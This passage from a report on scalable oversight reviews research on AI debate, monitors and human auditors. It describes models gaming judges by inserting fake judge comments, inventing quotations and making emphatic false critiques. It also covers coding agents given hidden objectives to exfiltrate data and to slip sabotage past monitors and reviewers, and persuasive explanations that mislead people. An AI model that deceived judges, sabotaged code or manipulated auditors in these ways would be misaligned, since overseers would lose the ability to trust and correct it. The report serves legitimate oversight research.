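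*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing collusion. The researchers prompted one model to give wrong answers to mathematics problems and its critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, then trained both with the usual debate rewards. The first model soon ignored its instruction and solved the problems, but the critic kept inventing errors, which made the judge less accurate. Prompted misalignment is mild, however, and models that had learned to cooperate against the judge might not stop so easily.

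Finally, the honest side must be able to work out its arguments. In the 2018 proof, it could use a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, which no real system could carry out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater needs far fewer steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form that people could check. For a large code change, they would have to document why every piece works, which would undo much of the saving in effort that made debate attractive.

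### Flaws that nobody can find

The halving procedure works only if the opponent knows which half is false. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can feasibly locate the flaw. If one of 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it, and would have to check 500 for a 50% chance.

The opponent may be certain that the argument is wrong and still lose. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime, meaning that its only factors are itself and 1. For a small number such as 8,051, the debater could divide the possible factors into three ranges, 2–30, 31–60 and 61–89, and claim that none contains a factor. The opponent would point to the last range, which contains 83, because 83 × 97 is 8,051.

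Now suppose that the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors. No published method finds them in reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The opponent knows that one of the ranges contains a factor but can't say which, so the debate moves to a range that probably contains no factors, and the liar isn't caught.

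An auditor could settle this case by running the Miller–Rabin test herself. The problem is serious when no such shortcut exists. She can't reject every argument that the opponent fails to refute, because a sound argument of 1,000 steps would look the same to her. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described the problem in 2020 after obfuscated arguments had emerged naturally in earlier debate experiments. A clearance for a large program could unintentionally take this form, as a list of 1,000 functions that each supposedly handle their inputs correctly.

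### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, relieves the opponent of having to find the flaw. The prover, whom Brown-Cohen and colleagues call Alice, splits her claim into parts. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate moves to that part, which she splits again, until human judgement settles a claim small enough to check. Leaving aside a scaling factor that makes later rounds worth more, Alice's reward in each round is:

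```
direction × (outcome − Bob's probability)
```

The direction is +1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high". The outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. A human judges the outcome in the last round. In earlier rounds, it comes from Bob's own estimates for the smaller parts, so Alice is rewarded for catching him in a contradiction, and Bob loses whatever she gains.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob can say that the whole claim is certainly false and still give each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that 90% is too low for some part, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. She also receives a reward at the start that depends on whether Bob's estimate supports her original claim. Here it doesn't, so on average she gains nothing from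 an argument with a flaw that nobody can find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her to this kind of result on average with limited extra computation. For an honest Alice to win, she must also know the correct answer to every part she might have to defend, and her argument must be stable. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, for some fairly small ρ.

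Arguments from many separate pieces of evidence can be stable. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, a quarter of those findings would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4. But if an argument needs all ten of its parts to be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each part is enough for one part always to be wrong. A clearance usually needs all its parts to be true. For example, "Every route into the service rejects old sessions" is false if one route accepts them.

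Instability reduces the method's usefulness more than its safety. Bob can defeat an unstable argument whether it is false or true, so the method may reject sound clearances. Instability also slows training. With three rounds, Alice and Bob need on the order of 4³ = 64 debates for a useful training signal when ρ is 4, but 10³ = 1,000 when ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having Alice supply overlapping tests, so that no single one is decisive, and perhaps using machine-checked proofs for the parts that need precision.

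The proven limit on Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3n), where n is the number of parts, which is about a billion for ten parts. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it builds him using the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. The method also assumes that the human is right in the last round, and it doesn't stop Alice from hiding information in how she words the parts.

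Its guarantee covers average rewards over many questions. That makes it more useful for training models than for deciding whether to approve a particular change, because the auditor may be reviewing a case that turns out worse than the average.

The theory's original main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects. Guan and Hou ran the first full trial with trained language models and reported misaligned incentives in *When Debate Fails*, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

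### Debate with human judges

Early experiments mostly used reading comprehension. The debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and could quote from it, while the judge hadn't seen it. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer difficult questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate between skilled humans beat consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) extended this to language models and found that making debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. On tasks where the debaters had no hidden text to quote, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first significant gain from training models to debate.

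An auditor can usually open the same files the models can, so she resembles a judge who has the text but lacks the expertise. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied people in roughly that position in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people and chose ten scientific and technological topics that few of them would know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that no such aircraft had ever existed.

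Participants chose between two specific statements, one true and one false, and said how confident they were. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending its assigned statement in three turns of at most 100 words, and chose again. In a separate group, a single copy acted as consultant for one of the statements.

| Procedure for human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
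|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate with a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate on the same question and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant, but the gain on related points was not. Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate, which is a poor result for an auditor who relies on one explainer.

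The gain from debate is encouraging but imprecisely measured. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. With a group that size, the final figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise could be a return to the average after an unlucky start.

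Carro and colleagues obtained the voting results by regrouping judgements from their debate experiments, so these aren't independent confirmation. They still suggest an easy improvement: have several auditors read the same debate and vote separately, then give more weight to the confident votes. Judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74.0% when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

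The statements were simpler than most code changes, and Carro and colleagues wrote them without expert verification. The debaters also had to defend whatever they were given. A model that could choose which falsehood to defend might pick one that is much harder to expose.

### When the judge is a model

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models, with mixed results. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that change could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

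When the prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief about the topic, it chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same kind of prompt, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. These tests may partly measure how closely a model follows its prompt, since the model was told both to hold the belief and to give it up for good reasons.

Panels of models did no better as they grew from three members to seven. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, because members tended to join the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of copies that didn't need to agree, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that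 mixed models and personas.

The human judges may have gained more because they had more to learn. Many of the facts were probably in the model judges' training data, so the debaters could give those judges little new information. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a more exact condition under which debate helps. Their set-up resembles a code audit. A model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic comments on it and is free to agree or disagree. A weaker model that can see the problem and the solution then judges whether the solution is correct.

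They compared this with open consultancy using macro-F1, a score that averages how well the judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict in a debate had worked through the solution themselves.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself |
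|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 53% |

The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the largest Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points.

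Where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. With no critic present, gpt-oss-20B worked through the solution in 82% of its correct verdicts, but a critic's opinion apparently led it to stop checking for itself.

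Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, they approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of these and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This suits auditing, where approving a harmful change is worse than delaying a good one.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges who read only the critic's opening statement scored as well as those who read the whole exchange, and reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. This fits poorly with the theory, in which debate works by narrowing the dispute over many turns. Rebuttals probably added little because the judges could check the objection themselves once they knew about it. For the session change, an auditor who hears that the code compares seconds with milliseconds can test it with an expired session without waiting for the defender's reply.

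Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the successful ones also used the more capable models. In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and described the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. An organisation could test for both requirements on cases with planted faults before relying on a critic. It would measure whether the critic finds more faults than its auditors do, and whether the auditors check what the critic reports.

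### What training does to the debaters

Debates between models that haven't been trained to win are weak evidence about how models with that training would behave. Kenton and colleagues trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on difficult mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. They trained one model in both roles and kept the judge fixed. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

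With no critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It began inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver kept its gains. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. Avoiding a later collapse in accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

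The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by penalising critiques over a limit, which they set between 50 and 150 words. They think the critic would probably exploit the judge without some such restriction, but the limit leaves little room to explain a subtle error. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions didn't help, because it was rewarded for getting them rejected, and by the end of training it rarely conceded anything.

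They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and put its claims in capital letters, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate. Rebuttals may therefore matter when the judge can't check an objection itself, which would explain why Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from them.

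Wells and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in a similar experiment. Their solver also became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge more, learning to attack correct solutions in harsh, emphatic language. In one version, the critic first agreed with the solution, then condemned it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer answer. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems, so they had to limit its reasoning artificially, and it had little left to learn about mathematics. That explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet isolated the cause, and word limits and the order of turns could matter as much.

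Both teams trained their models on mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. A critic can more easily make vague objections when its accusation is about a plan or a message, and no experiment has shown that a word limit would curb them in such cases.

### Deception Chess

Researchers can use chess to study advice from stronger players without waiting for stronger AI. In *Deception Chess*, a small series of games from 2023, a weak player faced a computer opponent with the help of three better players. One adviser was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make him lose. He knew that some of the advice was false.

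The player won the first game, which took about two and a half hours. He compared the positions that the suggested moves would lead to and avoided any that looked risky, without trying to work out who was lying. When asked afterwards, he put a 70% probability on one of the liars being the honest adviser.

That liar had given mostly good advice to build trust, and the game ended before he could use it. At one point the honest adviser recommended a bad queen move. The liar thought the move was good, so he talked the player out of it by making up a claim that the queen would be trapped. Later computer analysis showed that the claim was true.

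In the second game, a beginner advised by much stronger players lost because he captured a rook against the honest adviser's warning when he was short of time. Afterwards he correctly identified both liars, although he had to be told that there were two. The player who won the first game had misjudged his advisers.

The organiser ran only these two games. One win in two is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%, and both games included advisers, so we can't tell how either player would have done alone.

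## How human auditors respond to explanations

A correct accusation helps only if the auditor reads it, believes it and blocks the change. Several 2026 studies measured how often people do this, first with code, then with records of an agent's work and with written arguments.

### Developers who ignored a correct warning

Researchers at Northeastern University asked 107 developers to spend five hours building an online shop in Python, each with one of four advanced coding agents. Every agent also had a hidden objective, which was to send made-up personal data to an outside address. In some sessions a cheaper model watched the agent and showed the developer security warnings. A newsletter, Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, reports the results:

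| Sessions | Number | Developer merged the harmful code |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 88 | 83 (94%) |
| With a monitor | 19 | 12 (63%) |
| With a monitor that gave a correct, visible warning | 16 | 9 (56%) |

The monitor flagged 16 of the 19 attempts. Improving it would have helped much less than if developers had responded better to its warnings. If it had flagged all 19 and developers had responded in the same way, 10 or 11 of them would still have merged the code. If every developer had acted on the warnings that did appear, only three would have merged it.

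Six of the nine developers who merged the code after a correct warning had barely reviewed it. One participant said, "I'm always used to clicking approve directly." Some developers in the study did ask the agent about suspicious code, got a plausible answer and approved the change. They relied on assurance from the agent whose work they were reviewing, and that agent had a reason to mislead them.

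According to the newsletter, seniority offered no protection. Six of the nine (67%) had more than three years' experience, close to the 70% of all participants who did. But only four of the nine had a security background, compared with 86% of all participants, so knowing about security may have helped, though nine people are too few to be sure.

The developers' trust in coding agents rose during the task, from 3.52 to 3.71 on a five-point scale, and fell to 2.98 only when the researchers revealed the sabotage. The shop had to pass automated tests at each stage, and the developers took passing tests as a sign that nothing was wrong. The 11 who caught the sabotage had started with somewhat less trust than the others (3.18 versus 3.56).

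This habit suggests a use for the executable witnesses that an explainer can provide. A busy auditor may click past a paragraph in a side panel that warns about the session change. A failing test with an expired session would block the change until somebody dealt with it, because the system already requires tests to pass. The Northeastern study did not try this, but it would use the one signal the developers were already watching, the test results.

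The researchers induced the sabotage, so the study does not show how often agents would attempt it unprompted. It covered one application, one kind of harm and one simple monitor design. It included only 16 correct warnings, so the true share of developers who would ignore one could plausibly be from a third to three quarters.

### Two hours to find sabotage

Unlike the Northeastern developers, who were busy with other work, people auditing code in ASMR-Bench, a benchmark released in April 2026, only had to look for sabotage. The benchmark contains honest versions of the code for nine machine-learning studies, and sabotaged versions that change the main finding. An auditor receives one version, which has a 50% chance of being sabotaged, and estimates the probability of sabotage. The auditor also proposes up to five fixes, in order of preference.

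The main score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen sabotaged version gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose an auditor rates three honest versions 20%, 40% and 60%, and three sabotaged ones 30%, 70% and 80%. The sabotaged version has the higher rating in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect auditor scores 1.

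| Auditor | AUROC | First fix correct | One of five fixes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| People assisted by models | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |

The human auditors had 15 minutes to read the paper and 1 hour 45 minutes to examine the code. They also received a finished audit by GPT-5.2, and they said they relied heavily on models to understand the code. No group worked without a model, so the results don't show how much the models helped or whether the auditors added anything to the models' work.

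Part of the gap in AUROC may come from auditors using the scale differently. A cautious auditor might give 40% to a version that a more suspicious one would rate at 70%. Even if both rank their own cases well, some honest versions will score higher than sabotaged ones when their ratings are pooled. An organisation could correct for this by learning how each auditor uses the scale, for example from planted cases.

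Auditors could often find something odd easily, but it was harder to work out which oddities mattered, because real research code contains mistakes and strange decisions that have nothing to do with sabotage. Most of the human auditors' ratings were above 50%, although half of the versions were honest. An explainer that only points to suspicious lines would not help much with this problem. It would help more if it explained how a line changes the result.

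### A clearer display of the agent's work

Many agents record each step they take, often with summaries, and people use this record to check the outcome. Microsoft and University of Washington researchers studied how well this works with Magentic-UI, a system whose agent can use a web browser (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). They ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

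In the first study, participants worked with the agent through its existing display. One task was to find how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had estimated a child's price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

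The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a list of the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer. One assumption, for example, was that the family would bring no guests.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
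| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Text with linked evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard those tasks were. The participants' reasons are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

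A sensible process is weak evidence of a correct result. The explanation "The agent opened the website, found the prices and compared them" can be true even if the agent read the wrong price. Similarly, an agent can accurately report that it replaced the old clock function, ran the tests and saw them pass, even if the session change is wrong.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list of requirements and assumptions into the agent's full record, with links from each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

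| | Old display | New display | Effect size (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values, with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

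The gain in accuracy was two more correct verdicts out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display did not help them catch more errors. The gain came from two right answers that they had rejected with the old display. With so few participants, the true effect on accuracy could be anywhere from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the result for confidence only barely rules out no effect.

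Participants tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. The green tick beside each requirement marked complete may also have reassured them. The researchers made the display by hand from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as complete got a green tick. An explainer that checked the requirements itself could avoid repeating such errors, but when its own ticks were wrong, they might make an auditor just as confident.

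### Accepting the assistant's draft

In the Microsoft studies, people had to reach a verdict from the material they were given. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an assistant also supplies a verdict. They asked 71 university students to find failures in a shopping chatbot, such as unsafe advice or invented product details. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three AI assistants: one that suggested questions for the chatbot, one that assessed its replies, and one that drafted the report.

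With assistance, students judged that an average of 14.2% of their attempts had exposed a failure, compared with 4.0% without it. They also tried a wider range of approaches. But they saw the assistant's assessment before deciding what counted as a failure, so some of the increase could come from accepting its opinion. Because nobody independently checked the chatbot's replies, it is unclear how much of the increase came from exposing more real failures.

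The students treated suggestions and finished judgements differently. For the questions, 21 of the 71 used none of the assistant's suggestions, and 17 mixed them with their own. The assessments and reports mostly went through unchanged:

- The assistant flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges. The student recorded the same type of failure in 264 of them (96%) and the same severity in 222 (81%).
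- Students submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports without changing a word.

Agreeing with the assistant is not a mistake if the assistant is right. But several students thought it flagged harmless replies, and the students counted only 51 of the 310 exchanges as successful attempts, so they must have kept the assistant's label on many replies that they did not regard as successes. They seem to have left the label unchanged by default rather than because they were persuaded.

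The drafts also made the reports look more thorough, raising their median length from 16 words to 52. One student said they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it" when writing the assisted reports. A manager who received both kinds of report could easily take the longer one as a sign of closer attention, although the student may have thought less about it.

For an audit of the session change, this is a reason to keep the explainer's accusation separate from the form where the auditor records her decision. If the form already contains the words "no serious problem found", her signature adds little information. If it instead had an empty field for what happened to the expired session, she would at least have to look up the result.

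Park and colleagues distinguish assistance that gives people material to reason with from assistance that does part of the reasoning for them. An expired session for the auditor to try is the first kind, and a severity rating is the second. The students were mostly new to this work and had little time, so experienced auditors might edit more.

### Arguments that sound expert

Even auditors who read an explanation carefully can respond to the wrong features. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people multiple-choice exam questions, each with an answer and explanation from a language model. Each person saw 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones. The researchers told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, in one of several styles, from a plain statement to one with citations or flattery. For each answer, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose the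 main reason for their rating.

| Average trust, out of 7 | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Participant relied on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |

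Overall, participants trusted wrong answers slightly less than right ones, by about 0.4 points. They gave the explanation as their reason for about 65% of the ratings, and in those cases they trusted wrong and right answers almost equally. They told the two apart much better when they relied on what they already knew. On the hardest questions, and in medicine and business, they rated wrong answers slightly higher than right ones.

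An auditor who lacks the skill to judge an action has only the explanation to go on. If an explanation says that Python's standard clock function returns milliseconds, a Python programmer will know that this is false. An auditor who has never used Python can judge only whether the claim sounds right, unless she looks up the function or asks for a test.

The most trusted false explanations resembled an expert's writing. They tended to cite sources or statistics and keep a neutral tone, while flattery and displays of sympathy usually worked less well. The ranking of particular styles is less reliable than this general pattern. The study averaged only about 16 ratings of right answers for each of its 126 style combinations, so chance could easily have put some at the top.

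The results are also narrower than the term "attacks" suggests. The averages in the table compare trust in wrong answers with trust in right ones. They pool all the explanation styles, including plain ones, so they don't show how much trust the persuasive wording added. Fan and colleagues also filtered out the least convincing explanations beforehand. The study does show that fluent explanations give people who rely on them little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. But it measured trust, and a person might trust an answer moderately and still check it before acting.

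A debate gives the other side a chance to point out such weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested whether that is enough. Its researchers prepared 68 debates about four detective stories, in which one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of them, one side's speeches used a technique meant to exploit a weakness in human judgement:

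- repeating an early piece of information so that it dominates later ones
- making the argument longer
- including a logical fallacy
- using technical or legal jargon

Each of 369 participants judged one debate and received a small bonus for naming the culprit. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The design allowed a side to use the techniques whether or not it was telling the truth, so an honest debater could gain from them too.

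The estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for longer arguments, but none was statistically significant. The study therefore provides evidence that the four techniques have an effect when taken together, but not which of them matter. The researchers also kept only the manipulated debates that had moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. Unselected manipulations might have less effect.

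People who recognise the technique may be less likely to be persuaded by it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But the researchers asked about manipulation only after the verdict, and people may have been more inclined to see bias in a side they had already rejected.

The study also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the truthful side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may be due to a difference in difficulty between the two pairs of stories rather than to speaking order.

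Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. The stories may have made physical evidence easier to notice when it supported the correct verdict. Still, the result fits experience with code, where concrete evidence that the auditor can check is more useful than a persuasive account of motive.

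### An earlier warning, and a dispute about it

The people in these studies faced models that were instructed to mislead or that simply made errors. An older and more worrying claim is that ordinary training can teach a model to mislead. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people, or a stand-in for them, rate highly.

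In one experiment, students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Because people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded the model in training for passing the two simplest tests available. Other evaluators had three minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts, and the researchers tried two rewards for that task.

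| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Questions, reward based on human judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Training hardly improved the accuracy of the outputs. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the change for programs, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's incorrect programs passed all of those tests more often, and its code was harder to read. An auditor who tests an explanation with a few obvious inputs could likewise accept a wrong explanation.

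In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute the general point that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

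If Chandna and colleagues are right, the table still shows that one model's errors can be much harder for people to catch than another's, but not that ordinary training produces such models. An organisation that rewards its explainer for convincing auditors should measure the auditors' errors before and after training, since approval can rise while accuracy stays the same.

### Giving a verdict before seeing the model's

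People often agree with a model because they see its recommendation before forming their own opinion. One remedy is to make them decide first. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick judgement and makes people think through the problem. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose. Other versions delay the model's recommendation or let people choose when to see it, according to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024).

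This remedy has experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that cognitive forcing functions significantly reduced overreliance, meaning acceptance of wrong advice, compared with explanations alone. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others. Users also gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most, so auditors may switch the feature off if their organisation lets them.

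That experiment studied ordinary decisions made with AI advice, not hidden sabotage. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest adding cognitive forcing to displays of agents' work, but they did not test it. The technique would also need adapting for an auditor who can't judge the code herself. Before opening the accusation against the session change, she could write down what the service should do with a session that expired an hour ago. She doesn't need to know Python for that, and she can then compare the explainer's claim with what she wrote.

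### Quoting the evidence

Another remedy is to put the evidence next to the explanation. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues tested this in *Show me the evidence* (2026) with 208 people, who decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open two documents that the verdict was based on. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. A control group saw only the verdict and the system's certainty as a percentage.

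Participants in every condition named the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the system was right. But they used the documents less often when they also had an explanation, and returned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. This is a risk for auditors, who may not return to the documents if a false explanation is convincing. Participants who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations and less on the documents.

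Auditors are probably more likely to check evidence that is convenient to read. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who had links to outside sources clicked on at least one only 22–28% of the time. For the session change, the explainer should therefore quote the line that stores the expiry time in milliseconds, and the auditor's software should copy that line from the actual file. Opening a link to the file would take the auditor more effort, and a quotation typed by the model could be false.

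Evidence can also reassure people who don't examine it. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants accepted a wrong answer because the display showed support for every requirement they could think of. In Fan's study, citations made false explanations more convincing. Fan and colleagues propose automatically checking every citation and number and marking those that can't be verified, but they did not test this or their other proposed defences.

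### Shorter explanations and more auditors

The evidence for limiting length is indirect. In the detective debates, longer arguments had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but the confidence interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3. The researchers lengthened arguments and did not test a limit. Kenton and colleagues did limit the length of critiques, but their judge was a model, so neither experiment shows how a limit would change a human auditor's verdicts. A strict limit could also remove the details that make an accusation checkable, so it seems safer to limit the argument and leave room for those details.

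Researchers have tested separate judgements by several people more directly, although Carro and colleagues found the gains from voting by regrouping individual judgements after the experiment. How much an organisation would gain depends on how it combines the verdicts. Suppose each auditor has a 56% chance of merging harmful code after a correct warning, as in the Northeastern study, and one objection is enough to block it. If their decisions were independent, two auditors would both approve the code 32% of the time, and three would all approve it 18% of the time.

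Those figures are optimistic, because auditors who read the same plausible explanation will often make the same mistake. An auditor may also read less carefully if she knows two colleagues will look at the change after her. And if one objection blocks a change, the organisation will hold up more harmless changes with each auditor it adds. Keeping the auditors from seeing one another's verdicts would help, as would giving at least one of them the code and the test result without the explanation.

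### Warnings that stop the change

In the Northeastern study, 70% of the developers wanted the monitor to propose a fix and wait for approval, 19% wanted it to remove the harmful code and tell them afterwards, and only 9% preferred a warning alone. The study didn't measure whether either of the first two designs would have prevented more harm than a warning.

A proposed fix would at least require the developer to make a choice, but developers might start accepting fixes without thinking. It also raises the problem of trust again, because a monitor that can edit the code can damage it. For a serious accusation, the organisation could instead hold the change until the auditor has recorded the test result. For the session change, she would enter whether the service refused the expired session, and the software could check her answer against the log.

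## When the auditor lacks the concept

An auditor who has never used Python can ask a colleague about the session change, but no colleague or manual can help when an action depends on an idea that nobody has.

Take another invented case. A water company's agent proposes a new order in which to open and close 300 valves each night. It predicts that this will cut leaks by a fifth, because of a pattern in how pressure travels through the network. The engineers can read every instruction in the schedule, but they have never come across the pattern, and no textbook describes it. They could respond in four ways:

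| Response | In the valve case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the concept | Study examples until they can predict the agent's schedule for a new night | Whether the schedule is safe |
| Check each step | Have a program verify a calculation that no pipe exceeds its pressure limit | Any harm the calculation leaves out |
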